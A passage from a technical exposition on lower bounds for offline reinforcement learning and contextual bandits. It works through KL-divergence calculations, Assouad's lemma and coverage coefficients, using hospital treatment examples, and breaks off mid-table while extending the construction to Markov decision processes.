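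Penalised objectives cause a different problem. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study learners that can choose their actions as they go and whose objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The best policy is proportional to $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}$, and its probabilities sum to one. With three equally good actions and a uniform reference policy, each action has probability 1/3. Raising $\eta r$ by $\log2$ for the first action changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A hidden change in one reward therefore changes the best policy's probability for every action, so the loss is no longer a sum with one term per action. Ji and colleagues obtained their lower bound by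 using "a tailored decomposition of the Bayes prior" instead of the plain average over corners.

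## Measuring how well a fixed dataset separates two instances

To apply Assouad's lemma, a proof usually needs an upper bound on the KL divergence between the datasets of neighbouring instances. The calculation depends on how the records were collected.

### Independent records

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the dataset under two instances that share the data distribution $\mu(s,a)$. After action $a$ in state $s$, the outcome $y$ has distribution $P_{s,a}$ in the first instance and $Q_{s,a}$ in the second. The likelihood ratio of one record is

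$$\frac{\mu(s,a)\,P_{s,a}(y)}{\mu(s,a)\,Q_{s,a}(y)}=\frac{P_{s,a}(y)}{Q_{s,a}(y)}.$$

Taking the logarithm, averaging under the first instance and adding up over $n$ independent records gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=n\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{s,a}\,\|\,Q_{s,a}).$$

The behaviour policy affects $\mu$, but its probabilities cancel from the ratio as long as the policy is the same in both instances. The learner does not need to know the policy, a case that Bahrami and colleagues allow. State-action pairs with the same outcome distribution in both instances contribute nothing to the sum, so for two neighbours it usually has only one or two nonzero terms.

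The expected number of records of action $a$ in state $s$ is $n\mu(s,a)$. This is the effective sample size for any question about that action, and it can be far smaller than $n$. The hard instances that Chen and colleagues use for discounted MDPs have $m$ informative states with two actions each. Each of these actions has data probability $1/(2Cm)$, where $C$ is within a factor of two of the coverage coefficient. With 10,000 records, 100 informative states and $C=4$, each action has 12.5 records on average.

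If the effective sample size is zero, so is the KL divergence. Suppose half of all patients are mildly ill and doctors never give them the drug, which would raise their chance of recovery by 5 percentage points in one instance and lower it by 5 points in the other. The dataset then has the same distribution in both instances. Any policy's losses on the two instances add up to at least $0.5\times0.05=0.025$, so every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 0.0125 on one of them, however many records the hospital has.

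### When the behaviour policy differs between instances

If the first instance has data distribution $\mu$ and the second has $\mu'$, the ratio $\mu(s,a)/\mu'(s,a)$ remains in the likelihood ratio and adds $n\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu')$ to the divergence. This extra term splits into a part for the states and a part for the actions:

$$n\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu')=n\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_S\,\|\,\mu'_S)+n\sum_s\mu_S(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_b(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'_b(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

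Here $\mu_S$ and $\mu'_S$ are the distributions of the recorded states, and $\pi_b$ and $\pi'_b$ are the two behaviour policies.

The extra term can be larger than the original one. Suppose 55% of patients recover on the better of two drugs and 45% on the other, and doctors choose the better drug 60% of the time. If two instances differ in which drug is better, the outcomes contribute 0.020 per record to the KL divergence and the doctors' choices contribute 0.081. The coverage coefficient is $1/0.6\approx1.67$. As in other bandits where it is below 2, an algorithm can copy the more common choice.

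If $\mu$ is the occupancy of the behaviour policy in an MDP, changing a hidden transition probability also changes $\mu$, because it alters how often later states appear in the data. Chen and colleagues avoid this by balancing the two actions in each informative state. One action keeps the process in that state with probability slightly above $\gamma$, and the other with probability below $\gamma$ by the same amount. Their behaviour policy takes each action half the time, so the process stays with probability exactly $\gamma$ whichever action is better, and every instance has the same occupancy.

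### Gaussian and Bernoulli outcomes

For rewards with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, each record of the action adds 0.005 to the KL divergence between the datasets, so the divergence reaches 0.5 when the action has 100 records on average.

For an outcome with two possible values, such as recovery or no recovery, let $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ be the divergence between success probabilities $p$ and $q$. Then

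$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \le\ \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

Chen and colleagues derive the inequality from the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\int(p-q)^2/q$ for densities $p$ and $q$, which is never smaller than the KL divergence. When $P$ and $Q$ differ only slightly, the bound is about twice the KL divergence, which weakens the final result by a constant factor but doesn't change the rate.

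Hard instances often have two candidate actions, one with success probability $p+\alpha$ and the other with $p$, and the neighbouring instance swaps them. If each action has $k$ records on average, the KL divergence between the datasets is $k$ times the sum of the divergences in both directions. Bahrami and colleagues calculate this sum exactly and bound it with $\log(1+x)\le x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,p+\alpha)+\mathrm{KL}(p+\alpha,p)=\alpha\log\frac{(p+\alpha)(1-p)}{p(1-p-\alpha)}\ \le\ \frac{\alpha^2}{p(1-p-\alpha)}.$$

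The same difference $\alpha=0.01$ is much easier to detect when the outcome is rare:

| $p$ | Exact sum | Bound | Records per action for a KL of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0241 | 0.1011 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0102 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 470 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 1,250 |

Going from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of events, while going from 50% to 51% is easily lost in the noise. The bound suggests that the first change can be detected 25 times faster. The exact ratio is about 18, because the bound is loose when the gap is as large as $p$. At $p=0.001$ the gap is ten times $p$, and the bound is more than four times too large.

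Overestimating the KL divergence leaves a lower bound valid but weaker than necessary, whereas underestimating it can make the bound false. For example, replacing the factor $p(1-p-\alpha)$ with its largest possible value, 1/4, gives $4\alpha^2$. At $p=\alpha=0.01$ this is 0.0004, while the true divergence is 0.0070.

### Whole trajectories

Hospital records follow the same patient from hour to hour, so they form trajectories. The finite-horizon datasets that Chen and colleagues consider consist of $K$ independent trajectories of $H$ steps each, and a trajectory has probability

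$$\rho_b(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^H\pi_{b,h}(a_h\mid s_h)\,P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h),$$

where $\rho_b$ is the distribution of the first state. The same $\rho_b$ and behaviour policy apply in both instances and therefore cancel. The chain rule for KL divergence states that the divergence between two sequences is the sum of the expected divergences of each new item given the earlier ones. With known rewards this gives

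$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=K\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{s,a}d_h(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,Q_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

Here $d_h$ is the occupancy of the behaviour policy at step $h$ in the first instance, because the expectation in $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is under $P$. For $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, it is the occupancy in the second instance. The formula does not require the steps within a trajectory to be independent. It also needs no extra term when a hidden change makes some later states more common, because each comparison conditions on the current state and action.

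A common mistake is to count trajectories as if they were single transitions. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that combine a fixed dataset with data they collect themselves, and its hard instances illustrate the problem. A trajectory may enter one of $S_0$ informative states. At each step it stays there with probability $1-1/H$, whatever the action, and otherwise moves to a good or a bad state. When it leaves, the two are equally likely under every action except one in each informative state, which leads to the good state with probability $1/2+\theta$.

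Let $H=100$, $S_0=10$, $C^*=4$ and $\theta=0.1$, and suppose the dataset has 1,000 trajectories. A trajectory that enters an informative state spends about 63 steps there on average, so each candidate action in each state has about 1,580 records. In most of these records the process stays put, which is equally likely under every action. It exits in about 16 of them, and the KL divergence between an instance with no special action in that state and one with a special action is about 0.32. Counting only one record per trajectory would give 25 records and a KL divergence of 0.005. Because KL grows with the square of the gap, someone who made this mistake could set the gap about eight times too large and derive a false lower bound.

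The opposite mistake is to count all $KH$ transitions in the dataset for every step when transition probabilities may change from step to step. Only $K$ of them carry information about any one step, so the resulting bound is valid but too small by a factor of about $\sqrt H$ when the risk falls as one over the square root of the number of records.

### Data from a rule that adapts

Doctors may prescribe a drug more often after seeing it work. The probability of the next action then depends on all earlier records. If the same rule turns past records into action probabilities in both instances, these probabilities still cancel. For a dataset of $n$ decisions, the chain rule gives

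$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}_P[N(s,a)]\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{s,a}\,\|\,Q_{s,a}),$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ occurs in state $s$. The expected count replaces $n\mu(s,a)$. Wu and colleagues use a version of this formula for a fixed dataset and adaptively collected data together, with one term for each source.

The expected counts can differ greatly between instances. Suppose a hospital gives a new drug to 100 patients, and to 300 more only if the average benefit among the first 100 is positive. The benefit has standard deviation 1 and mean $-0.05$ in the first instance and $+0.05$ in the second, so each treated patient contributes 0.005 to the KL divergence. The average among the first 100 is positive with probability 0.31 in the first instance and 0.69 in the second, so the expected number of treated patients is 193 in the first and 307 in the second. The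 corresponding KL divergences are 0.96 and 1.54. By Pinsker's inequality, the first implies that the overlap $1-\mathrm{TV}$ is at least 0.31, and the second only that it is at least 0.12. Both bounds hold, so the proof should use the instance with the smaller expected count.

The expected counts are often hard to calculate because the rule is complicated or unknown. Wu and colleagues avoid calculating them by comparing instances in which one of $M$ actions is slightly better with a reference instance in which all $M$ are equally good. In the reference instance, the expected counts of the $M$ actions in a state add up to at most the expected number of visits to that state, so the average count per action is at most $1/M$ of these visits, whatever the rule is. This bounds the average KL divergence over the $M$ alternatives, which is enough for a lower bound on the average error.

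### Probabilities near zero and one

Small datasets allow large gaps, so a formula for the gap may give a probability outside $[0,1]$. Suppose a proof sets the gap to $\alpha=\sqrt{p(1-p)/(2k)}$ for an action with $k$ records. With $p=0.9$ and $k=3$, $\alpha\approx0.12$ and the success probability $p+\alpha$ is about 1.02.

Bahrami and colleagues require $\alpha\le\frac12\min(p,1-p)$. This keeps all the probabilities valid and ensures that $1-p-\alpha\ge(1-p)/2$, so the sum of the two divergences is at most $2\alpha^2/(p(1-p))$. The condition on $\alpha$ is why their theorem has an upper limit on $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues instead define the gap as the minimum of several terms, one of which is a constant, so their lower bound levels off for small datasets.

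A probability of exactly zero causes a different problem, because it can make the KL divergence infinite however hard the two instances are to tell apart. Suppose a drug has a side effect in 1% of patients under $P$ and in none under $Q$. A single case rules out $Q$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite for any number of records. But among ten patients under $P$, the side effect appears with probability only $1-0.99^{10}\approx0.096$, which is also the total variation distance between the datasets.

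Reversing the order solves the problem here, since $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=10\log(1/0.99)\approx0.10$. It doesn't help if there are two drugs, exactly one has the side effect, and the instances differ in which one, because both divergences are then infinite. A proof can avoid this by giving the harmless drug a small positive risk too, as Bahrami and colleagues do with probabilities $p$ and $p+\alpha$, where $p>0$, or by using another measure.

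### Hellinger distance and chi-squared divergence

The squared Hellinger distance is $\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2=2(1-A)$, where $A=\int\sqrt{pq}$ is the affinity of the two distributions. It is finite even when their supports differ. The Cauchy–Schwarz step in the proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives $A^2\le(1-\mathrm{TV})(1+\mathrm{TV})$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-A^2}.$$

For independent records, the affinity of the datasets is the affinity of one record raised to the power $n$. If the data distribution is the same in both instances, the affinity of one record is the average of the affinities at each state and action, weighted by $\mu(s,a)$, so coverage again enters through these weights.

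In the example with two drugs and ten patients on each, the affinity is $0.99^{10}\approx0.904$, so TV is at most 0.43. The TV is actually 0.096, so the bound is loose but still usable.

Hellinger distance also helps with normal rewards, for which $A=e^{-\mathrm{KL}/4}$. At a KL divergence of 2, the true overlap is 0.317. The lower bound on it is 0.205 from Hellinger distance, 0.070 from the sharper form of Bretagnolle–Huber, and 0 from Pinsker's inequality. For trajectories and adaptively logged data, KL is usually more convenient because Hellinger distance has no equally simple formula in terms of expected counts.

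Chi-squared divergence is most useful when a proof compares a mixture of instances with a single instance. The logarithm of a mixture's likelihood is hard to average, but its square expands into pairs. For a mixture that picks one of the distributions $P_i$ uniformly at random,

$$1+\chi^2\big(\overline P\,\|\,Q\big)=\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\int\frac{p_i\,p_j}{Q},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are independent random choices, $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the densities, and $Q$ in the denominator stands for its own density. Total variation is at most $\frac12\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

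Consider 100 types of patient with $k$ records each and normal noise. Under $Q$ the drug has no effect on anybody. Under the mixture it has an effect of $+t$ or $-t$ on each type, with independent random signs. The pairs then give

$$1+\chi^2=\cosh\!\Big(\frac{kt^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{100}.$$

If $kt^2/\sigma^2=0.1$, the chi-squared divergence is 0.65 and TV is at most 0.40. Each individual sign vector has a KL divergence of 5 from $Q$, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on TV. If the signs were known, an algorithm could use them to combine the evidence from the 100 types, but when they are random, positive and negative effects tend to cancel in any fixed combination.

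The chi-squared divergence of the whole dataset is usually a poor choice for comparing two single instances, because $1+\chi^2$ multiplies over independent records and can grow exponentially with $n$. The Bernoulli bound avoids this by using chi-squared to bound each record's KL divergence, then summing the KL divergences over the records.

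## A complete lower bound for one-step decisions

The contextual bandit is the simplest setting that requires every step of the proof. A hospital treats $S$ equally common types of patient and must decide for each type whether to give a drug. Without the drug, patients of every type recover with probability $\frac12$. With it, patients of type $s$ recover with probability $\frac12+\theta_s\Delta$, where $\theta_s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $0<\Delta\le\frac14$. Doctors gave the drug to a fraction $1/C$ of the patients of every type, with $C\ge2$, and the dataset holds $n$ independent records. Each sign vector $\theta$ defines one instance, so the family has $2^S$ members.

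### Checking the coverage

The bound is meant for the class of all contextual bandits with $C^*\le C$, so every corner of the cube has to respect this limit. A record shows type $s$ with the drug with probability $1/(SC)$, and type $s$ without it with probability $(1-1/C)/S$. The best policy visits type $s$ with probability $1/S$, so the coverage ratio for that type is

$$\frac{1/S}{1/(SC)}=C\ \text{ if }\theta_s=+1,\qquad \frac{1/S}{(1-1/C)/S}=\frac{C}{C-1}\ \text{ if }\theta_s=-1.$$

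The second ratio is at most $C$ exactly when $C\ge2$. In that case, every corner has $C^*=C$ except the one where the drug harms everybody, which has $C^*=C/(C-1)$.

With $C=1.5$ the check fails. Doctors would give the drug to two thirds of the patients, so $C^*$ would be 3 at every corner where the drug harms at least one type, and almost the whole family would lie outside the class.

### The calculation

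As in the earlier example with 100 types, the local losses on two neighbours add up to $\Delta/S$ for any policy, randomised or not, so Assouad's lemma applies with $m=S$ and $\beta=\Delta/S$.

Neighbours differ only in the drug's effect on one type, and about $n/(SC)$ records bear on that effect. The behaviour policy is the same at every corner and cancels. The KL divergence between neighbouring datasets is therefore

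$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{n}{SC}\cdot2\Delta\log\frac{1+2\Delta}{1-2\Delta}\ \approx\ \frac{8n\Delta^2}{SC}.$$

Setting this to $1/2$ gives

$$\Delta=\frac14\sqrt{\frac{SC}{n}}.$$

By Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is then at most $1/2$, and the lemma yields

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-J_\theta(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ \frac S2\cdot\frac\Delta S\cdot\frac12=\frac\Delta4=\frac1{16}\sqrt{\frac{SC}{n}}.$$

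The approximation slightly understates the KL divergence, and so overstates the lower bound. For $n\ge SC$, the gap $\Delta$ is at most $1/4$ and the exact divergence is at most 0.55, so the bound holds rigorously with $1/17$ in place of $1/16$. For smaller datasets, we can keep $\Delta=1/4$, and the loss stays above $1/17$.

With $S=100$, $C=4$ and $n=40{,}000$, each type has 400 records, 100 of them with the drug, and the formula gives $\Delta=0.025$. The drug's recovery rate is either 52.5% or 47.5%. The average over 100 patients has a standard error of 5 percentage points, as large as the difference between the two possible rates. Every algorithm loses at least about 0.006 on some instance in the family, or six recoveries per thousand patients.

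To guarantee a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, an algorithm needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{SC}{256\,\varepsilon^2}$$

records. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 15,625, or about 39 treated patients of each type. If doctors had given the drug to one patient in 40, it would be 156,250. Fewer records cannot be enough, but the calculation does not promise that this many will do.

### Too large or too small a gap

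The number of records per uncertain action is $k=n/(SC)$. For a gap $\Delta$, the lower bound is $\frac\Delta2(1-2\Delta\sqrt k)$, which is largest at $\Delta=1/(4\sqrt k)$. This gap corresponds to a KL divergence of $1/2$, which is therefore the best choice when a proof uses Pinsker's inequality.

The table shows the trade-off between frequent mistakes and serious ones at several gaps with $k=100$. The third and fourth columns, calculated with a normal approximation, describe the rule that gives the drug to a type if more than half of its treated patients recovered. No rule does better on average over the corners.

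| Gap $\Delta$ | KL between neighbours | Types misjudged, of 100 | Loss of the rule | Bound from Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.005 | 48 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0125 | 0.125 | 40 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 |
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 31 | 0.0077 | 0.0062 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 16 | 0.0079 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 0.002 | 0 |

Setting $\Delta=0.1$ while keeping the total variation distance at $1/2$ would give an incorrect lower bound of 0.025, about ten times the rule's actual loss. If the gap stays fixed as $n$ grows, the loss falls exponentially in $n$, which gives rise to gap-dependent rates.

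### The same instances in published proofs

Rashidinejad and colleagues used these instances for $C^*\ge2$ and obtained the same rate, $\sqrt{SC^*/n}$, but finished the proof with Fano's method and a Gilbert–Varshamov packing. With their constants, the bound for the hospital with 40,000 records is 0.00027, 23 times smaller than the one from Assouad's lemma. Their Fano step gives no bound for fewer than 16 types, although a test between two instances covers those cases.

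Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, used Assouad's lemma on almost the same family and got a constant that gives 0.0011. Two steps explain why this is smaller than 0.0062. They bounded the KL divergence by eight times its approximate value, which lowers the constant by a factor of $\sqrt8$, and they rounded the policy to a sign vector, which lowers it by another factor of 2. Together, these steps make the lower bound on the number of records 32 times smaller. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) states the lemma for the same cube of signs to study penalised objectives.

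### Data from near-experts

When $C^*$ is below 2, what the doctors did is itself evidence about what is best. With a single type of patient this evidence is overwhelming. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that the rule of copying the most frequent action then has an expected loss of at most

$$\exp\Big(-n\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac1{C^*}\big)\Big).$$

If doctors are right two thirds of the time, $C^*=1.5$ and the upper bound's exponent is 0.059 per record. The loss is then at most 0.003 after 100 records and about $3\times10^{-26}$ after 1,000. The lower bound is also exponential, but its exponent at $C^*=1.5$ is 0.69 per record, nearly 12 times as large, so the two bounds don't determine exactly how fast the loss falls.

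With several types, copying can fail because a limit on $C^*$ guarantees that doctors are mostly right overall, but not about each type. At $C^*=1.1$, they may slightly favour the wrong action for a group that makes up nearly 10% of patients. If the choice decides whether those patients recover, copying loses nearly 0.1 however large the dataset becomes.

The best possible rate for two or more types, up to constants and logarithms, is

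$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{n}}+\frac Sn,$$

and Assouad's lemma can produce both terms.

The second term comes from types that never appear in the data. Suppose the doctors are perfect, so $C^*=1$. Let $S-1$ rare types each have probability $1/n$, with one common type making up the rest. For each rare type one of two treatments always works, the other never does, and $\theta_s$ determines which. If type $s$ is missing from the data, neighbouring instances look exactly alike. A single record of that type settles the question, because the doctor chose the right treatment. The KL divergence is infinite here, but the total variation distance is simply the probability that the type appears, $1-(1-1/n)^n\approx0.63$. Since $\beta=1/n$, the lower bound is

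$$\frac{S-1}{2n}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^n\ \approx\ 0.18\,\frac{S-1}{n}.$$

With only one type, every record concerns that type, so this source of error disappears. That is why the single bandit has an exponentially small loss and the contextual bandit does not. Rashidinejad and colleagues took their own bound for $C^*=1$ from earlier work on imitation learning, in which an algorithm learns to copy an expert.

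For $1<C^*<2$ they built a family with doubt about only some of the patients. A share $2-C^*$ belongs to one common type that needs no decision. The remaining share, $C^*-1$, is split equally among $S$ types for which the doctors chose each of two actions half the time. Every action that the best policy takes then has coverage ratio exactly $C^*$. An uncertain action has $n(C^*-1)/(SC^*)$ records, so a KL divergence of $1/2$ allows the gap

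$$\Delta=\frac14\sqrt{\frac{SC^*}{(C^*-1)\,n}}.$$

Mistakes affect only the share $C^*-1$ of patients, and the lemma gives

$$(C^*-1)\frac\Delta4=\frac1{16}\sqrt{\frac{SC^*(C^*-1)}{n}}.$$

As $C^*$ approaches 1, each uncertain type has fewer records, so the undetectable gap grows. But the group shrinks faster than the gap grows. At $C^*=2$ the formula agrees with the original construction.

| $C^*$ | Source of the loss | Bound, 40,000 records | Bound, 4 million records |
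|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | noisy outcomes | 0.0062 | 0.00062 |
| 2 | noisy outcomes | 0.0044 | 0.00044 |
| 1.1 | noisy outcomes for 10% of patients | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |
| 1 | types missing from the data | 0.00046 | 0.0000046 |

All rows have $S=100$. With 100 times as many records, the loss from noisy outcomes falls by a factor of 10, because the error in an average is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The loss from missing types falls by a factor of 100, because the share of patients whose type may be missing from the data is proportional to $1/n$. With 40,000 records, the loss from missing types is the larger of the two when $C^*$ is below about 1.02.

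### How lower confidence bounds match the rate

The lower-confidence-bound algorithm applies pessimism to each type separately, with a penalty of the form $\sqrt{L/N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of records of the pair $(s,a)$ and $L$ is a logarithmic factor. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the algorithm attains the contextual rate for every $C^*\ge1$ without taking $C^*$ as an input.

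The proof sorts the types by how well the data cover them. Types whose best action never appears in the data contribute at most $4SC^*/(9n)$ to the expected loss. Types with probability below $2C^*L/n$ contribute at most $2SC^*L/n$, because there are only $S$ types. For some of the other types, doctors chose the best action at least ten times as often as all the alternatives combined. The algorithm then penalizes the alternatives so much more that it almost certainly picks the best action, even if the difference in reward is tiny.

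That leaves the types on which doctors were less consistent, and there cannot be many of them. Let $\bar\mu(s)$ be the probability that a record shows type $s$ with an action other than the best one. At least a fraction $1/C^*$ of all records show the best action, so summing over the remaining types gives

$$\sum_s\rho(s)\ \le\ C^*\sum_s\mu(s,\pi^*(s))\ \le\ 10\,C^*\sum_s\bar\mu(s)\ \le\ 10\,C^*\Big(1-\frac1{C^*}\Big)=10\,(C^*-1).$$

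The loss on each type is at most about twice the penalty of its best action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*L}{n}}\sum_s\sqrt{\rho(s)}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{C^*L}{n}}\sqrt{S\cdot10\,(C^*-1)},$$

which is the first term of the rate when $C^*$ is below 2. For larger $C^*$, the sum of the $\rho(s)$ is at most 1, and the total is of order $\sqrt{SC^*L/n}$.

Analyzing reward errors alone would give $\sqrt{S/n}$ even for perfect doctors. The improvement comes from counting how often the algorithm picks a wrong action.

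The rates match, but the actual numbers differ greatly. To simplify the analysis, Rashidinejad and colleagues used the penalty $\sqrt{2000\log(2SA/\delta)/N(s,a)}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\delta=1/n$. In the hospital with 40,000 records, this is about 18 for the drug and 10.5 for withholding it. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm would never give the drug, whatever the recorded outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives penalties of 0.21 and 0.12 if the confidence intervals for all 100 types and both actions must hold simultaneously with probability 95%. With these smaller penalties, if the drug helps every type by 2.5 percentage points, the algorithm still withholds it from about 87% of types and loses 0.022, three and a half times the lower bound.

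For a single bandit, no one penalty works well for all values of $C^*$. A very large penalty makes the algorithm copy the most frequent action, which attains an exponential rate at $C^*=1.5$ but fails at $C^*=6$. A moderate penalty attains $\sqrt{C^*/n}$ up to logarithmic factors at $C^*=6$ but does not attain the exponential rate at $C^*=1.5$.

Whether pessimism looks necessary also depends on how a theorem defines its class of problems. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) describes a result that choosing the action with the highest *upper* confidence bound is minimax optimal for offline bandits as well, up to logarithmic factors, if the criterion ignores how well the data cover the best action. Pessimism does better under a criterion weighted by the difficulty of learning the best policy, particularly when the logged decisions were nearly optimal.

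The coefficient $C^*$ can also overstate the difficulty. If doctors choose uniformly among $A$ treatments, $C^*=A$ whether one treatment is optimal or most are. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that when $K$ treatments are suboptimal and the rest are optimal, the unpenalised rate is $K/\sqrt{An}$ up to logarithms. For $A=100$ and $K=10$, this is a tenth of $\sqrt{A/n}$, the rate when only one treatment is optimal. The result covers only uniform logging.

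### From contexts to sign patterns

Real patients differ in age, blood pressure and many other measurements, so hardly any two are of the same type. If $S$ grows without limit while $n$ stays fixed, the lower bound stays at the constant $1/17$, and no algorithm can learn a good policy without some assumption that connects different patients.

One option is to assume that the mean reward belongs to a known class $\mathcal F$ of functions. The hypercube proof requires only a set of contexts on which functions in $\mathcal F$ can produce every combination of signs. The pseudo-dimension measures how large such a set can be. It is the largest $d$ for which there are points $z_1,\dots,z_d$ and thresholds $r_1,\dots,r_d$ such that, for every sign vector $\theta$, some function in $\mathcal F$ is above $r_i$ at each $z_i$ with $\theta_i=+1$ and below $r_i$ at each $z_i$ with $\theta_i=-1$. Linear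 functions of $d$ features have pseudo-dimension $d$, no matter how many different patients there are.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora place the hospital's types on $d$ such points, with all thresholds at $\frac12$, and obtain $\sqrt{Cd/n}$ in place of $\sqrt{SC/n}$. Their measure of coverage is more general than $C^*$. A policy $\pi$ has transfer exponent $\rho$ and transfer factor $C$ if every function $f$ in the class satisfies

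$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^*-f]\big)^{2\rho}\ \le\ C\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f^*-f)^2\big],$$

where $f^*$ is the true mean reward. In words, a function that fits the logged data well cannot be far wrong about the value of $\pi$. For $\rho=1$, the smallest such factor never exceeds the concentrability coefficient.

The lower bound for general $\rho\ge1$ is of order $(Cd/n)^{1/(2\rho)}$. Halving the loss takes 16 times as many records at $\rho=2$, compared with four times as many at $\rho=1$. The rate is slower for $\rho>1$ because doctors in the family used for the proof give the uncertain drug with probability $(2\Delta)^{2\rho-2}/C$, which falls as the gap shrinks. The hardest behaviour policy therefore gives that drug less often as $n$ grows, whereas any one hospital has a fixed policy. The theorem's stated sample-size condition contains $C^{1/(\rho-1)}$, which is undefined at $\rho=1$, but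 the proof works there for $C\ge1$ once $n$ exceeds $Cd/8$.

The $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate therefore holds even at $C=1$, where the concentrability class has the much faster rate $S/n$. At $C=1$ in this family, doctors always give the drug, and the function class fixes the recovery rate without it at one half. The algorithm still has to learn from noisy outcomes whether the drug does better, whereas under $C^*=1$ the doctors' choice is correct by assumption. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) draws the same contrast, between $\sqrt{S/n}$ and $S/n$, for another measure of difficulty.

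Nguyen-Tang and Arora also give a pessimistic algorithm that matches their lower bound for $\rho\ge1$ and large enough $n$, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of actions. The algorithm does not require $\rho$ or $C$ as input.

The theorem takes the worst case over function classes too, so a particular class with pseudo-dimension $d$ can be easier than the bound suggests. Suppose we know that the drug's recovery rate is either 40% or 60% for each of 100 types. This class has pseudo-dimension 100, but the gap cannot go below 0.1. With $C=4$ and 160,000 records, the simple rule of treating a type if most of its treated patients recovered loses a few millionths, while $\frac1{16}\sqrt{Cd/n}$ is 0.003. To prove a bound for one particular class, we must check that it contains all the sign patterns at the gap the proof needs.

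Restricting the policies instead of the rewards avoids this problem, since the proof can then make the gap as small as it likes. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) proves a lower bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\cdot\mathrm{Ndim}(\Pi)}{n}}$$

for every policy class $\Pi$, where doctors take the best policy's action with probability at least $1/C$ in every context. A pessimistic algorithm matches it up to logarithms. Here $\mathrm{Ndim}$ is the Natarajan dimension. With two actions, it is the largest number of contexts on which policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. If a hospital considers only rules that give the drug above some cut-off age, the dimension is 1, because no such rule treats a younger patient and not an older one. With $C=4$ and 40,000 records, the hypercube bound falls from 0.0062 to 0.0006, although the loss is now relative to the best cut-off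 and not to the best possible rule.

*Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) gives an earlier bound for doctors who change how often they choose each action as results come in. If each action has probability at least $g_t$ at record $t$, the sum of the $g_t$ replaces $n/C$. When $g_t$ falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the sum is about $2\sqrt n$, so 40,000 records guarantee only about 400 observations of any one action, and the worst-case loss shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$.

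## Extending the construction to decisions over time

The easiest way to get a bound for a Markov decision process is to repeat the one-step problem. Suppose a new patient arrives at every step, whatever happened to the previous one. The discounted total reward is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward per step, so a total loss of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a loss of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ per step. The one-step bound becomes

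$$n\ \ge\ \frac{SC}{256\,(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ comes only from the change of scale, because no decision in this example has a lasting effect. When actions affect later states, the required number of records grows by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Chen and colleagues prove this with a family of MDPs in which a wrong choice shortens the time spent in a good state.

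### States that each hide a better action

The MDPs have $S$ states, numbered from 0 to $S-1$, and two actions. States 1 to $m=S-1$ are informative, meaning that $\theta_s$ determines which action is better in state $s$. State 0 is the same in every instance. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that gives state 0 probability $1-1/C$ and each informative state probability $1/(Cm)$, with $C>2$.

| State and action | Reward | Next state |
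|---|---|---|
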